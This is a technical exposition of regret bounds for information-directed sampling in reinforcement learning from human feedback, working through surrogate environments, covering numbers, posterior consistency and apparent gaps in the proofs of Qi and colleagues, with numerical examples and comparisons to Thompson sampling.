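A fixed baseline gives every policy the same standard of comparison and saves the learner from searching over pairs. However, the learner's policy should improve with training while the baseline stays the same, so the person's choice becomes easier to predict.

Suppose the learner's best response so far is 5 units of reward better than the baseline response, and the learner has to determine whether a new response is 0.405 units better or worse than its best. If a person compares the new response with the best one, the label yields 0.029 bits. If a person compares it with the baseline, the new response wins either 99.6% or 99.0% of the time, and the label yields about 0.0008 bits. Comparing with the baseline therefore takes roughly 37 times as many labels to gain the same information, and each further unit of reward between the best response and the baseline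 multiplies that number by about 2.7.

A gap of 5 is large, though. At a gap of 2, where the model beats its baseline 88% of the time, the learner needs only a little over twice as many labels. Using a fixed opponent is therefore slightly inefficient early in training and becomes seriously inefficient only if the model gets far better than its starting point.

Li and Yan proved that using a weak fixed baseline as the opponent can stall a learner for a long time. In one instance of their construction, a model can give three responses, with rewards of 0, 8 and 10, and the baseline gives the worst one 9,998 times in 10,000. Each of the two good responses beats the bad one more than 99.9% of the time, so the comparisons provide almost no information about which good response is better. With a probability of at least 1/64, the learner's policy remains at least 0.01 short of the best one, after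 the KL penalty, in every round from the second to the 10,000th. That probability and shortfall are both small, and the proof covers a learner that explores by optimism, not one that uses IDS. But Algorithm 1 would collect the same kind of comparisons, and its information term wouldn't make it avoid them, because the term counts the hidden rewards whether or not the person's choice is predictable.

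The remedy is to let the opponent improve too. Li and Yan's own algorithm compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous round's policy. *Bias-Robust Bayesian Optimization via Dueling Bandits* (2021) describes a form of IDS where the opponent is always the option that currently looks best. The learner calculates how much comparing each alternative with that option would reveal. It then chooses an alternative, and the probability of showing it, to minimize the information ratio. In the remaining rounds it compares the current best option with itself, which yields no information. This requires one calculation per alternative, so the learner again avoids searching over pairs. The information term also measures what the learner would gain from the comparison that will take place, which would address the problem of hidden rewards as well. Extending this to long trajectories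 would be harder, since the bonus would no longer split into separate terms for each step.

### Which losses count

Qi and colleagues count regret only for the policy the learner picks. The baseline's trajectories add nothing to the regret, however bad they are, even though a person has to read one in every round.

*Utility-based Dueling Bandits as a Partial Monitoring Game* (2015) uses a stricter rule, under which the learner receives the average reward of the two options it shows. If the baseline falls 1 unit short of the best policy, it adds 0.5 to the regret in every round, or 5,000 over 10,000 rounds, no matter how well the learner's own policy does. Under this rule, Algorithm 1's regret would grow in proportion to T unless its baseline were already optimal. An algorithm whose comparison policy improves can achieve low regret under either rule.

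Counting regret for only one policy makes sense when paid raters compare the responses. It makes less sense when a product's users do, because half of what they read would come from the old model throughout training.

Labels are also free in Algorithm 1, which asks a person for a comparison in every round, even after the answers have stopped changing its policy. Jeon and Van Roy instead study a learner that is charged for each question. A developer who pays for each comparison would have to add a rule for when to stop asking.

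## What is a surrogate environment, and what does a covering number count?

Suppose a chatbot can ask its users a clarifying question, and a fixed share of them will answer it. If that share can be any number between 0 and 1, a learner would need infinitely many bits of information to know it exactly, one for each binary digit. A regret bound that contains the entropy of the environment is then infinite and guarantees nothing. But the learner can act well without knowing every digit. If asking is worthwhile whenever more than 60% of users answer, it is enough to know that the share is about 80%.

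### Trading accuracy for information

Rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory, gives the minimum information needed to describe something to a given accuracy. A photograph saved at lower quality takes fewer bits (the rate) and differs more from the original (the distortion). For a learner, the natural measure of distortion is lost reward.

*Deciding What to Learn* (2021) credits Russo and Van Roy with bringing the idea to exploration. Thompson sampling keeps trying new actions in search of the best, which is slow when there are many actions. Among 1,000 equally promising styles, finding the best takes about 500 trials on average, but finding one of the top ten takes about 90. Russo and Van Roy proposed looking for a good enough action, and proved a regret bound that depends on the information needed to find one.

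Dong and Van Roy (2018), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions*, applied the idea to Thompson sampling itself. They define the distortion between two possible environments as the reward lost by taking the best action for one when the other is true. They then divide the environments into cells within which this loss never exceeds ε, and prove that

Bayesian regret(T) ≤ √(Γ × information about the cell × T) + εT,

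where Γ is a limit on the information ratio. The learner only has to find the right cell, and pays at most ε per round for not knowing more.

This helps most when there are very many actions. Suppose rewards are linear in 20 known features and the learner plays 10,000 rounds. With 10,000 actions, the entropy of the best action gave a bound of 960. With 10⁴⁷⁰ actions, the entropy can reach 1,082 nats, and the same formula gives 10,400, which is more than the learner could lose. Dong and Van Roy's bound is about 3,570 for any number of actions. The cells appear only in their proof, so the Thompson sampling algorithm does not change.

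*Regret Bounds for Information-Directed Reinforcement Learning* extended the method to problems with many steps and made the coarse version of the environment a target for IDS. Its proof represents each cell by a random choice between two of its environments. Moradipari, Pedramfar and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Bayesian Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling in Reinforcement Learning*, found that this construction relies on a lemma that doesn't apply. They used the average of the cell instead, and Qi and colleagues do the same.

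### How far apart are two environments?

Before grouping similar environments, the learner needs a measure of similarity. Qi and colleagues introduce one based on the logarithms of probabilities. If P and Q are two candidate predictions of what follows each state and action, their distance is

ℓ(P, Q) = the largest value, over all states and actions, of Σ |log P(x) − log Q(x)|,

where the sum covers the possible outcomes x, and becomes an integral when the outcomes are continuous. This log-ratio distance is very sensitive to rare outcomes. Suppose that under P one user in 1,000 files a complaint, and under Q one in 100,000 does.

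| Measure | Distance between P and Q |
|---|---|
| Sum of the differences in probability (ℓ₁ distance) | 0.002 |
| KL divergence, D(P‖Q) | 0.0036 |
| KL divergence, D(Q‖P) | 0.0009 |
| Log-ratio distance | 4.6 |

The log-ratio distance is the same in both directions, unlike the KL divergence. It also satisfies the triangle inequality, so the direct distance between two environments is never more than the distance by way of a third. If no probability exceeds B, the ℓ₁ distance is at most B times the log-ratio distance. Environments that are close in log-ratio distance therefore give nearly the same predictions.

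The sensitivity to rare outcomes makes two assumptions necessary. First, every probability (or density, for continuous outcomes) must be either zero or between two fixed positive numbers, β and B. Second, the set of possible environments must be compact, which here means that finitely many balls of any given radius can cover it. A ball is the set of all environments within that radius of its centre.

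The chatbot with a completely unknown response rate violates both assumptions. If we consider only the outcome "the user answers", about 35 balls of radius 0.1 cover the rates from 0.001 to 1. Covering rates down to one in a million takes 69 balls, and covering rates arbitrarily close to zero takes infinitely many. So a developer would have to rule out extremely small rates in advance.

Qi and colleagues point out that their assumption still allows probabilities of exactly zero, but they also assume that any mixture of two candidate environments is itself a candidate. If an outcome had probability zero in one environment and 10% in another, mixtures of the two would give it every probability in between, including positive ones below β, which their assumption rules out. All the candidate environments must therefore agree on which outcomes are impossible, and the learner must have this information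 before it starts.

### From balls to a surrogate

With a distance and a tolerance ε, the construction takes three steps.

1. For each step of a trajectory, cover the possible transitions with balls of radius ε/(6BH²) and the possible reward distributions with balls of radius ε/(6BH).
2. Put two environments in the same cell if they fall in the same balls at every step. If an environment falls in several overlapping balls, assign it to one of them.
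3. Represent each cell by the average of its environments, weighted by the learner's current beliefs. The surrogate environment is the average of the cell that contains the true environment.

The balls for transitions are smaller because predicting the wrong next state can affect all the later rewards, which add up to as much as H, while a mistake about one step's reward affects only that reward. With these radii, the errors over all H steps add up to at most 2ε/3.

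In these papers, an ε-value partition divides the environments into cells so that, for any two environments in a cell, the best policy for the first earns at most ε less in the second than in the first. Applying this property in both directions shows that the best policy for any environment in a cell earns within 2ε of the optimum in every other environment in that cell, so the learner can safely stop investigating once it knows the cell.

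For example, suppose the chatbot's learner assigns probability 0.3 to a response rate of 80%, 0.1 to 81%, and 0.6 to 50%. The first two rates share a cell, whose weighted average is 80.25%. The true cell is unknown, so the surrogate is 80.25% with probability 0.4 and 50% with probability 0.6. Identifying the exact rate takes 0.90 nats of information, while identifying the cell takes 0.67. In practice the saving is much larger, because telling 80% from 81% takes about 600 times as many answers as telling 80% from 50%.

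Qi and colleagues state two properties of the surrogate:

- Its log-ratio distance from the true environment is at most ε/(2BH²) for transitions and ε/(2BH) for rewards.
- Thompson sampling's expected regret in the true environment is at most ε per round higher than in the surrogate. Their analysis of IDS uses Thompson sampling as a comparison.

The second property depends on the surrogate being an average of the environments in the cell. If the learner's beliefs about different steps are independent, any fixed policy earns in the surrogate what it would earn on average across the cell. Replacing the true environment with the surrogate therefore doesn't bias the comparison between policies.

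The proof of the first property has a gap. Balls in log-ratio distance aren't convex, so the average of several environments can lie outside the ball that contains them. Qi and colleagues prove that a mixture of two environments stays within twice the radius, but they then apply this result to a whole cell, which may contain infinitely many environments. The average of many environments can lie more than twice the radius away. It does stay within (M − 1)/ln M times the radius, where M = B/β, and this factor is 3.9 when the largest density is ten times the smallest. Using smaller balls closes the gap, but more of them are needed.

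### What K(ε) counts

A covering number is the smallest number of balls of a given radius needed to cover a set. Qi and colleagues obtain K(ε), the number of cells, by multiplying the covering numbers for transitions and rewards at every step. With 100 balls for the transitions and 50 for the rewards at each of two steps, K is (100 × 50)² = 25 million.

The regret bound depends on K only through its logarithm, which is about 17 nats in this example. Finding one cell among K takes at most log K nats, just as finding one winning style among eight takes 3 bits. The surrogate is hard to use directly in this argument because the average of a cell shifts as the learner's beliefs change. The proof therefore tracks the cell's index, which never changes. Data can't provide more information about the surrogate than about the cell, so the information gained over the whole run is at most log K.

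In a tabular problem, where the states and actions are few enough to list, Qi and colleagues give the bound

log K(ε) ≤ 3SAH × log(6H²√S / ε).

With S = 10 states, A = 5 actions, H = 4 steps and ε = 1/10,000, the calculation is:

- 3SAH = 3 × 10 × 5 × 4 = 600
- 6H²√S / ε = 6 × 16 × 3.162 × 10,000 ≈ 3,036,000, whose natural logarithm is 14.93
- log K ≤ 600 × 14.93 ≈ 8,960 nats

K could then be a number with about 3,890 digits. Since one human choice yields at most 0.69 nats, a learner would need at least 13,000 comparisons to collect 8,960 nats from choices alone. The learner also learns about transitions by watching the states, and it can act well long before it has found the exact cell.

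The derivation of this formula divides the environments according to three quantities instead of using the balls: the expected reward of each action, the expected value of the next state, and the length of the vector that lists the values of all the states. The length doesn't separate environments properly. If two states are worth 3 and 1 in one environment and 1 and 3 in another, the vectors have the same length, but a policy that heads for the first state earns 3 in one environment and 1 in the other.

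The formula still holds, because a correct count is smaller. To get this count, we work backwards from the last step. For each state and action, we add the expected reward to the average recorded value of the next state, and record the sum to a fixed precision. A state's recorded value is the highest recorded sum among its actions. If two environments have identical records, the value of the first one's best policy differs between them by at most H(H + 3)/2 units of that precision. For H = 4 this is 14 units, so a precision of ε/14 is enough. Each of the 200 combinations of state, action and step then has 560,000 possible records, so log K is at most 200 × ln 560,000 ≈ 2,650 nats.

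Learning the whole environment takes far more information. *Regret Bounds for Information-Directed Reinforcement Learning* gives an upper bound of 2S²AH × log(SHT) on the information that T rounds can provide about all the transitions, which is about 51,600 nats here over 10,000 rounds. The bound has an extra factor of S because a complete description includes the probability of every next state, whereas choosing an action only requires knowing how good the next state will be on average.

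### When there are too many states to list

A table is useless if the states are partial texts or conversations. In the linear case, each state and action has d known features, and the predictions are weighted sums of them. The learner knows the features and has to find the weights. Qi and colleagues bound log K by

dH × log K_F(ε),

where K_F(ε) is the number of balls needed to cover the possible weights for one feature. This counts the weights for transitions only. Counting those for rewards as well doubles it.

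The numbers of states and actions no longer appear in the formula, but K_F can still depend on them. Each feature's weight is a set of numbers specifying how that feature affects the probability of every next state. If those effects can follow any pattern, K_F grows enormously with the number of states, so the formula is useful only if something else restricts the effects.

*Regret Bounds for Information-Directed Reinforcement Learning* gave a count for the linear case that grew only with dH. Moradipari and colleagues showed with counterexamples that this count is wrong. The original argument compares two environments by adding up the weights over all next states. But if an action always leads to a good state in one environment and to a bad state in another, the probabilities add up to 1 in both, so the sums don't distinguish the two environments. For finitely many states, the corrected count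 grows in proportion to dHS, where S is the number of states.

They also describe a case where the number of states doesn't matter. Suppose each step's transitions are a mixture of ten fixed, known patterns of user behaviour, its rewards are a mixture of ten known reward patterns, and only the proportions are unknown. With four steps, the learner has to find 80 numbers, whether there are ten states or ten billion. We can't use the theorem to check whether a real problem has so simple a structure.

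### How fine should the cells be?

A smaller ε means more cells and so more to learn, while a larger ε allows more error in every round. For the same tabular problem over 10,000 rounds, the formula of Qi and colleagues gives:

| Tolerance ε | log K at most (nats) | Total error at most (Tε) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4,810 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 6,190 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 7,570 | 10 |
| 0.0001 | 8,960 | 1 |
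| 0.00001 | 10,340 | 0.1 |

Making the cells ten times finer always adds about 1,380 nats, while the reduction in error shrinks with each step, from 900 units to less than 1. More generally, *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (2023) restates the result that the least information needed for a given tolerance is a convex function of the tolerance and never rises as the tolerance grows. Each equal increase in tolerance therefore saves no more information than the one before.

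Qi and colleagues set ε = 1/T, which limits the total error over the run to 1 unit. This is convenient but not the best choice. The first part of their regret bound depends on √log K, so raising ε from 0.0001 to 0.01 lowers that part by 17% and adds 99 units of error. The total bound falls whenever the first part exceeds about 590 units.

### Acting without computing the surrogate

Nobody could list cells whose number has thousands of digits, let alone average the environments in each one. *Regret Bounds for Information-Directed Reinforcement Learning* already noted that finding the surrogate requires an inefficient grid search. In Approximate-IDS, Qi and colleagues therefore keep the surrogate in the proof but remove it from the algorithm. The learner uses the whole environment as its target, and each step's reward gets the same kind of bonus as in the additive rule:

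new reward = expected reward + (λ/2) × average of D(plausible environment ‖ average environment).

The earlier bonus covered only predictions about the next state, while the KL divergence D here also covers the reward at that step. A developer could estimate the averages by sampling environments from the learner's current beliefs. Qi and colleagues suggest finding the best policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which is commonly used to train language models in RLHF.

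The chatbot example shows why the whole environment can be used in place of the surrogate. If the learner assigns equal probability to response rates of 80% and 50%, the average is 65% and the mean divergence is 0.051 nats. With λ = 10, asking the question earns a bonus of 0.25. If the candidates are 80% and 81%, the mean divergence is 0.00008 nats and the bonus is 0.0004. Differences within a cell barely change the bonus, so the learner mostly ignores them even if nobody defines the cells.

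To make this precise, Qi and colleagues prove that replacing the surrogate with the whole environment changes the total reward plus bonus of any policy by at most

(λ/2) × ε × (1 + 2 log(1/β)).

With λ = 10, β = 0.01 and ε = 1/10,000, this is about 0.005 units of reward per trajectory.

The proof uses a new distance, the log-ratio distance, because the bonus contains logarithms of probabilities, and these can differ greatly between two environments that are close in ℓ₁ distance. Suppose a complaint has probability 0.001 in one environment, almost zero in another, and m in the average environment. In the first environment, complaints add 0.001 × ln(0.001/m) to the divergence, which grows without limit as m approaches zero. In the second, they add almost nothing. The ℓ₁ distance between the two environments is only about 0.002, but the log-ratio distance would put them in different cells.

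Qi and colleagues conclude that the ℓ₁ distance can't guarantee the result, but they also assume that no possible outcome has a probability below β, which rules out the example. When a probability p stays between β and 1/β, changing p by some amount changes p log p by at most 1 + log(1/β) times that amount. Replacing one step of their proof with this bound gives the same kind of guarantee for the ℓ₁ distance. ℓ₁ balls are also convex, so the average of a cell can't fall outside its ball. The log-ratio distance makes the proof of Approximate-IDS work, but under their assumptions the older ℓ₁ distance would also have worked, with a simpler proof.

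With either distance, Approximate-IDS can't use the small tabular count. Environments whose best policies earn the same can still lead to different predictions, which affect the bonus, so the cells have to fix all the transition probabilities. With ten states, each of the 200 combinations of state, action and step has nine free probabilities, for a total of 1,800. Fixing them at the precision that ε = 1/10,000 requires takes roughly 30,000 nats before counting the rewards, compared with 2,650 for cells that only fix values.

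The bonus leaves out both the baseline's trajectory and the person's choice. Mutual information is never negative, so dropping these terms can only lower the estimate of how much information a round would provide, and the regret proof still works. In text generation, every plausible environment predicts the same next state, so the whole bonus comes from differences in the hidden step rewards.

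## What regret bound follows, and does its proof hold?

Theorem 4.10 of Qi and colleagues puts the pieces together. If a learner runs Algorithm 1 with λ = √(α²TH / log K(ε)), then for sufficiently large T

Bayesian regret(T) ≤ α√(T H log K(ε)) + Tε + T₀.

The first term is the usual square root of the product of an information ratio, an amount of information and the number of rounds, with α²H as the upper limit on the ratio. Tε is the regret added by treating similar environments as one. T₀ is the burn-in, a constant that covers the early rounds and for which the theorem gives no value. With ε = 1/T and α at its maximum of H + 1, the bound grows like H^(3/2)√(T log K). A differently formatted version of the paper states the same bound as Theorem 1.

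The paper then applies the theorem to particular kinds of problem. The table leaves out the last two terms.

| Setting | Result | Main term of the bound |
|---|---|---|
| States and actions few enough to list | Theorem 4.14 | αH√(3SAT log(6H²√S/ε)) |
| Predictions linear in d known features | Theorem 4.15 | αH√(dT log K_F(ε)) |
| The linear case with one step (dueling bandit) | Corollary 4.16 | 2√(dT log K_F(ε)) |
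| Approximate-IDS | Theorem 5.2 | α√(2TH log K(ε)) |

For Approximate-IDS, the term Tε also grows by a factor of 1 + (λ/2)(1 + 2 log(1/β)), so ε has to be small.

*Regret Bounds for Information-Directed Reinforcement Learning* gives a tabular bound of order √(S²A²H⁴T) for a learner that observes its rewards. Qi and colleagues get √(SAH⁴T) for a learner that observes only which trajectory a person preferred. With 10 states and 5 actions, the second bound is about seven times smaller, which is surprising because preferences are much poorer feedback than rewards.

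### The bound in numbers

Take the problem from the previous section, with S = 10, A = 5, H = 4, 10,000 rounds and ε = 1/10,000. The formula for log K gives 8,956 nats. With α = 5, the main term is

5 × √(10,000 × 4 × 8,956) ≈ 94,600.

A trajectory's reward is at most 4, so even a learner that received no reward in any round would have regret of at most 40,000 after 10,000 comparisons. The bound at that point is more than twice as large, so it guarantees nothing.

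| Rounds | Main term | Most that any learner can lose | Main term per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 94,600 | 40,000 | 9.5 |
| 63,000 | 252,000 | 252,000 | 4.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,083,000 | 4,000,000 | 1.08 |
| 100,000,000 | 12,030,000 | 400,000,000 | 0.12 |

The bound becomes informative at around 63,000 rounds, before adding T₀. That is a lot of comparisons for a tiny problem with ten states and five actions.

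Some of the excess is easy to remove. Using the smaller tabular count of about 2,650 nats lowers the main term at 10,000 rounds to about 51,500, and the bound then becomes informative near 17,000 rounds. If all states are worth nearly the same and rewards vary little, α might be 2 instead of 5, and the main term would be 37,900 even with the original count, just under the maximum loss. Approximate-IDS needs roughly 30,000 nats, which raises the main term to about 245,000.

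A regret bound can be loose and still correct. The IDS learner of Jeon and Van Roy, for example, did hundreds of times better than its bound guaranteed. But the theorem of Qi and colleagues guarantees nothing, even for very long runs, unless its proof holds.

### The five steps

**Step 1** compares IDS with Thompson sampling. On its own objective, IDS does at least as well as Thompson sampling would with the same beliefs. The inequality behind the additive rule then gives

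regret ≤ (1/2λ) × (sum of Thompson sampling's information ratios) + (λ/2) × (total information) + Tε.

Equation A.7 in the paper's appendix limits the total information to log K.

**Steps 2 and 3** bound the ratio for Thompson sampling. Its regret comes from errors in the average environment's predictions for the policies that might be best, and new data would reveal those same errors. The ratio is therefore at most W/2, where W measures how widely these policies spread over states and actions. In a one-step problem, W is α² times the number of responses that the learner thinks might be best. In a tabular problem, W is at most SAH(H + 1)².

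**Step 4** uses posterior consistency. If the learner's beliefs converge on the true environment, only one best policy remains in the limit, and W should fall to α²H. From some round on, the average W is therefore at most 2α²H and the ratio is at most α²H.

**Step 5** substitutes the chosen λ, which balances the two main terms, and adds T₀ for the rounds before step 4 takes effect. Each of those rounds can incur regret of up to H, so H × T₀ would be the safer constant, but the difference hardly matters while the size of T₀ is unstated.

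Step 4 removes the factor of √(SA). In the example, W can be as high as 5,000, and the proof replaces this with 2α²H = 200. A more cautious proof could use 5,000 in every round and would not need posterior consistency or a burn-in, but its main term would be five times as large, about 473,000. So the improvement over earlier work comes from what happens in the limit, not from comparisons being better feedback than rewards.

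The argument comes from Moradipari and colleagues, who used it for Thompson sampling in ordinary reinforcement learning. They say their own result holds in the limit of infinitely many rounds and warn that T₀ can be large and may dominate the bound in practice.

### What posterior consistency assumes

Assumption 4.9 of Qi and colleagues requires the learner's beliefs to converge on the true environment as data accumulate. Moradipari and colleagues explain that their version of the assumption fails only if two environments would produce the same distribution of histories, which no amount of data could distinguish. Such pairs are unusual when the learner sees rewards, but they are everywhere when it sees only comparisons, because people's choices never reveal the overall level of reward.

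This problem looks fixable. The overall level doesn't affect which policy is best, and W depends only on how the best policies behave and how widely values vary. Step 4 would probably hold under the weaker assumption that beliefs converge on everything that affects those two things.

Assuming consistency is harder to justify when the algorithm decides which data to collect. In the earlier example, the new writing style has a 10% chance of being better than the familiar one by 0.25 and is otherwise worse by 0.25. The baseline here always uses the familiar style. In a run of 10,000 rounds, where λ is 120, the learner starts by trying the new style. If that style is better, people choose it in 56% of comparisons, so an unlucky run of losses is still quite possible. Once it has lost 11 more comparisons than it has won, the learner assigns only a 0.7% probability to its being better, and the additive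 rule goes back to the familiar style. From then on, both responses in every pair use the familiar style, so the rater's choice is a coin flip and the learner's beliefs never change.

When the new style is better, this happens with probability e^(−2.75), or about 6%. A larger λ lowers this probability but never to zero, so the assumption is false in this example for any fixed λ. Thompson sampling avoids the problem because, as long as it gives the new style any chance of being best, it will eventually draw that possibility and try the style again. The consistency assumption was therefore much safer in the paper that introduced it than in the later one that reused it.

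The regret in the example is still acceptable. Getting stuck adds 0.25 regret per round. Averaged over the prior, this comes to about 16 over 10,000 rounds, compared with a main term of 83. The chance of getting stuck shrinks like 1/√T because λ grows like √T, so this part of the regret grows no faster than √T. The theorem's bound can hold even when its assumption fails, but it then needs a different proof.

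The proof also doesn't establish the theorem's claim that T₀ is independent of T, because λ depends on T. The claim is natural for Thompson sampling, which has no setting that depends on the length of the run, so a long run starts out exactly like a short one. An IDS learner planning for a million rounds uses a λ about ten times as large as one planning for 10,000, along with a finer surrogate. It therefore shows people different things from the first round on, and its beliefs may converge at a different speed. Consistency gives each λ its own burn-in at best, but the theorem needs a single T₀ that works for all of them.

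### When does the information ratio fall?

Suppose a one-step problem has 100 possible responses, any of which might be best. Then W is 100α². Step 4 requires W to fall below 2α², so nearly all the responses must stop contributing to W.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, every choice has a nonzero probability in every environment, so no finite number of comparisons can rule a response out completely. A response adds α² to W whether its chance of being best is one in a billion or one in two, so W stays at 100α² in every round.

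The proof mishandles responses that aren't best. Each contributes a fraction to W whose numerator and denominator approach zero at the same rate as the learner becomes more certain. The fraction therefore keeps its value, but Qi and colleagues treat it as vanishing. With α = 1, the correct bound on the information ratio is 100/2 = 50, which Russo and Van Roy proved for unrelated actions in 2014.

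Moradipari and colleagues avoided the error by also assuming that the best policy in almost every environment takes almost every action some of the time. This holds if, for instance, the learner only considers policies that act at random in a small share of cases. Qi and colleagues list removing this assumption among their improvements, but it was needed to avoid the error.

Even with the assumption, it takes a very long time to get close to the limit. Suppose every policy picks one of the 100 responses at random 1% of the time, and the learner spreads its remaining uncertainty equally over the other 99.

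| Learner's confidence in the best response | W |
|---|---|
| 99% | about 50α² |
| 99.99% | about 2α² |

Even when the learner is 99% sure of the answer, W is still 25 times too high for step 5. In this example, nearly all of the exploration happens during the burn-in and its regret is counted in T₀, so the main term describes a learner that has almost finished learning.

This also changes how to read the result for dueling bandits, whose main term grows like √d. Russo and Van Roy bound the information ratio by d/2 when rewards are linear in d features, and using that bound would multiply the regret bound by another factor of order √d. The corollary removes that factor by taking the same limit.

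### Counting rewards that nobody saw

Equation A.7 would be a problem even if step 4 were sound. It concerns the total information, which the proof limits to log K.

Qi and colleagues define the learner's history as the trajectories and people's choices, without the hidden step rewards. The objective's information term does count those rewards. A.7 sums this term over all rounds and equates the result with the information the history contains about the true environment's cell. That information can't exceed log K, but the equality holds only if everything counted in a round also enters the history.

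A small example is enough to check this. Two environments are equally likely. The baseline's response is known to have a reward of 0.5, and the learner's response has a reward of 0.905 in one environment and 0.095 in the other. Seeing the learner's reward once would reveal the true environment, but the rater's choice points to the right one only 60% of the time. Since there are two cells, log K is 1 bit.

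In the first round, the sum counts 1 bit of information, because the unseen reward would reveal the environment. The learner sees only the rater's choice, which leaves it 60% sure of one environment, with 0.971 bits of uncertainty remaining. In the second round, the unseen reward would resolve that uncertainty, so the sum adds another 0.971 bits. The total after two rounds is 1.971 bits, nearly twice the limit. If the learner keeps testing the same response, the totals grow as follows.

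| Rounds completed | Information counted (bits) | Information received (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.029 |
| 2 | 1.971 | 0.057 |
| 3 | 2.914 | 0.084 |
| No limit | about 39 | 1 |

The learner's beliefs converge in this example, so posterior consistency doesn't exclude it. The paper's assumption that no possible outcome is too improbable rules out a reward that settles the question with certainty, but replacing it with one that leaves a little doubt changes these figures only slightly.

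The bound failed in the same way for the forgetful learner that kept rediscovering the winning style. Here the learner never received the reward, rather than forgetting it, so the sum counts the same bit repeatedly.

The burn-in T₀ cannot absorb the surplus either, because it is constant. The bound from step 1 multiplies the total information by λ/2, and λ grows like √T, so an extra 38 bits adds a term that also grows like √T. In this example, the bound would still grow like √T, but with a larger factor in front. With infinitely many possible reward functions, the surplus might keep growing. If the two environments differ only in the overall level of reward, the choices give the learner no information, yet the count reaches 10,000 bits after 10,000 rounds.

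A.7 would be correct if the history included the rewards, but then the learner would have to observe them, and the problem would no longer be RLHF. Moradipari and colleagues use the same chain of inequalities correctly because their learner observes its rewards and includes them in the history.

None of these examples has regret above the bound in Theorem 4.10, and the stated rate may well hold for many problems. But the examples, which can be checked with a pocket calculator, show that the published argument doesn't establish that rate.

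The proof of Theorem 5.2, the bound for Approximate-IDS, uses A.7 again and also has a smaller gap of its own. It bounds how much worse Approximate-IDS does than IDS in each round, given the same history, and then adds the regret bound for IDS. But that regret bound applies only when IDS collected the data, and here Approximate-IDS collected it. The smaller gap is easy to fix by comparing Approximate-IDS directly with Thompson sampling, as step 1 does for IDS, which also removes the factor of √2 from the main term.

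### What a repair would cost

Other regret bounds for RLHF often depend on the slope of the sigmoid, or of the curve used in its place. Where the curve is nearly flat, a large difference in reward barely changes how people choose, so learning is slow. The bound in Theorem 4.10 doesn't contain the slope. Qi and colleagues say in Remark 4.11 that the assumption of posterior consistency already accounts for it. If the curve were completely flat, people would choose at random, the learner's beliefs would never change, and the assumption would fail.

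That is correct for a completely flat curve. But consistency only requires the learner's beliefs to converge eventually, and the slope determines how long that takes. If raters are right 60% of the time, each choice gives 0.029 bits about which of two equally likely environments is the true one. If they are right 50.1% of the time, it gives about 0.000003 bits, one ten-thousandth as much. Beliefs converge in both cases, so both satisfy the assumption. The theorem gives both the same main term, so the difference must appear in T₀.

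A proof that counts only the recorded choices makes the slope visible. Take a one-step problem with A responses and K possible reward functions, and let κ be the smallest slope of the sigmoid over the differences in reward that can occur. The argument is short:

1. For each response, let x be its reward minus the baseline's. The learner is unsure about x, and the variance of x measures how unsure it is.
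2. The rater's choice provides at least 2 × variance of σ(x) nats, by a standard inequality between KL divergence and differences in probability.
3. Differences in σ(x) are at least κ times the differences in x, so the choice provides at least 2κ² × variance of x.
4. Thompson sampling's squared regret in a round is at most A times the variance of x, averaged over the responses it might show. Its information ratio is therefore at most A/(2κ²).
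5. Every choice enters the history, so the total information really is at most log K.

The usual decomposition then gives

Bayesian regret(T) ≤ (1/κ) × √(A T log K / 2).

This bound doesn't require posterior consistency or a burn-in. It applies to Thompson sampling, and to IDS if the information term in the objective counts only what the rater's choice would reveal. It doesn't cover Algorithm 1 as written, whose objective also counts information that the learner never receives, so the repair changes the algorithm as well as the proof.

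The cost depends on the reward range R_max, the largest possible difference in reward between two responses. For 10 responses, 1,000 possible reward functions and 10,000 rounds, the results are:

| R_max | Smallest slope κ | 1/κ | Regret at most | Most that any learner can lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 5.1 | 2,990 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.0177 | 57 | 33,300 | 40,000 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 22,000 | 13,000,000 | 100,000 |

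The guarantee is useful when the reward range R_max is 1, barely improves on the trivial limit when it is 4, and is worthless when it is 10, because 1/κ grows roughly like e^R_max. *Avoiding exp(R) Scaling in RLHF Through Preference-Based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sets out to remove this exponential dependence.

The calculation is pessimistic in assuming the smallest slope in every comparison. When two responses are close in quality, the slope is near its maximum of 0.25, so a learner that mostly shows close pairs would do much better than the table suggests. With a fixed baseline, however, close pairs become rarer as the learner's policy improves.

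For trajectories of many steps, the repair is incomplete because the proof of Qi and colleagues needs a separate amount of information for each step, which a choice between total rewards doesn't provide. Treating each complete trajectory as one action avoids this problem, but then A becomes the number of possible trajectories, and the bound is useless again unless the rewards share some structure. A full proof for their setting must show how much a choice between total rewards reveals about the steps that matter, and that amount would almost certainly depend on the slope of the sigmoid.

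## How do other exploration rules compare, and what does a large reward gap cost them?

The IDS theorem for RLHF has no term for the slope of the sigmoid, but a repaired proof would need one. Thompson sampling and optimism, the two main alternatives to IDS, depend on the same slope, which makes many of their regret bounds grow exponentially with the reward range. Some recent algorithms avoid this exponential growth.

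### Thompson sampling with the two latest policies

Wu and Sun (2024), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, adapt Thompson sampling to comparisons. Each round has three steps.

1. As in ordinary Thompson sampling, the learner draws one environment, with its transitions and rewards, from its current beliefs and finds the best policy for it.
2. It runs this policy and the previous round's policy once each.
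3. It draws pairs of reward functions from its beliefs and checks how far they disagree, on average, about the reward gap between the two trajectories. It asks a person only if the disagreement exceeds a threshold ε.

The opponent therefore improves along with the learner, whereas the algorithm of Qi and colleagues keeps the same baseline. Using an older policy as the opponent also avoids comparing two nearly identical responses once the policy is almost deterministic. Wu and Sun count regret for both policies, which only doubles the total because each policy runs once as the new policy and once as the opponent.

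The threshold in step 3 determines how many labels the learner requests. Over a million rounds, ignoring all other factors, a threshold of 0.001 gives regret of order 1,000 with up to a million labels. A threshold of 0.032 gives regret of order 32,000, or only 0.03 per round on average, with about 1,000 labels. Wu and Sun cite a lower bound by Sekhari and colleagues which implies that no algorithm can improve on this trade-off in its dependence on T.

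Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, their bound is

Bayesian regret(T) ≤ Tε + H² D_P √(T log N_P) + (1/κ) D_R √(T log N_R).

κ is again the smallest slope of the sigmoid. N_P and N_R count the candidate transitions and rewards, much as covering numbers do, and D_P and D_R are their eluder dimensions. When a language model only writes text, the transitions are known, so the middle term disappears.

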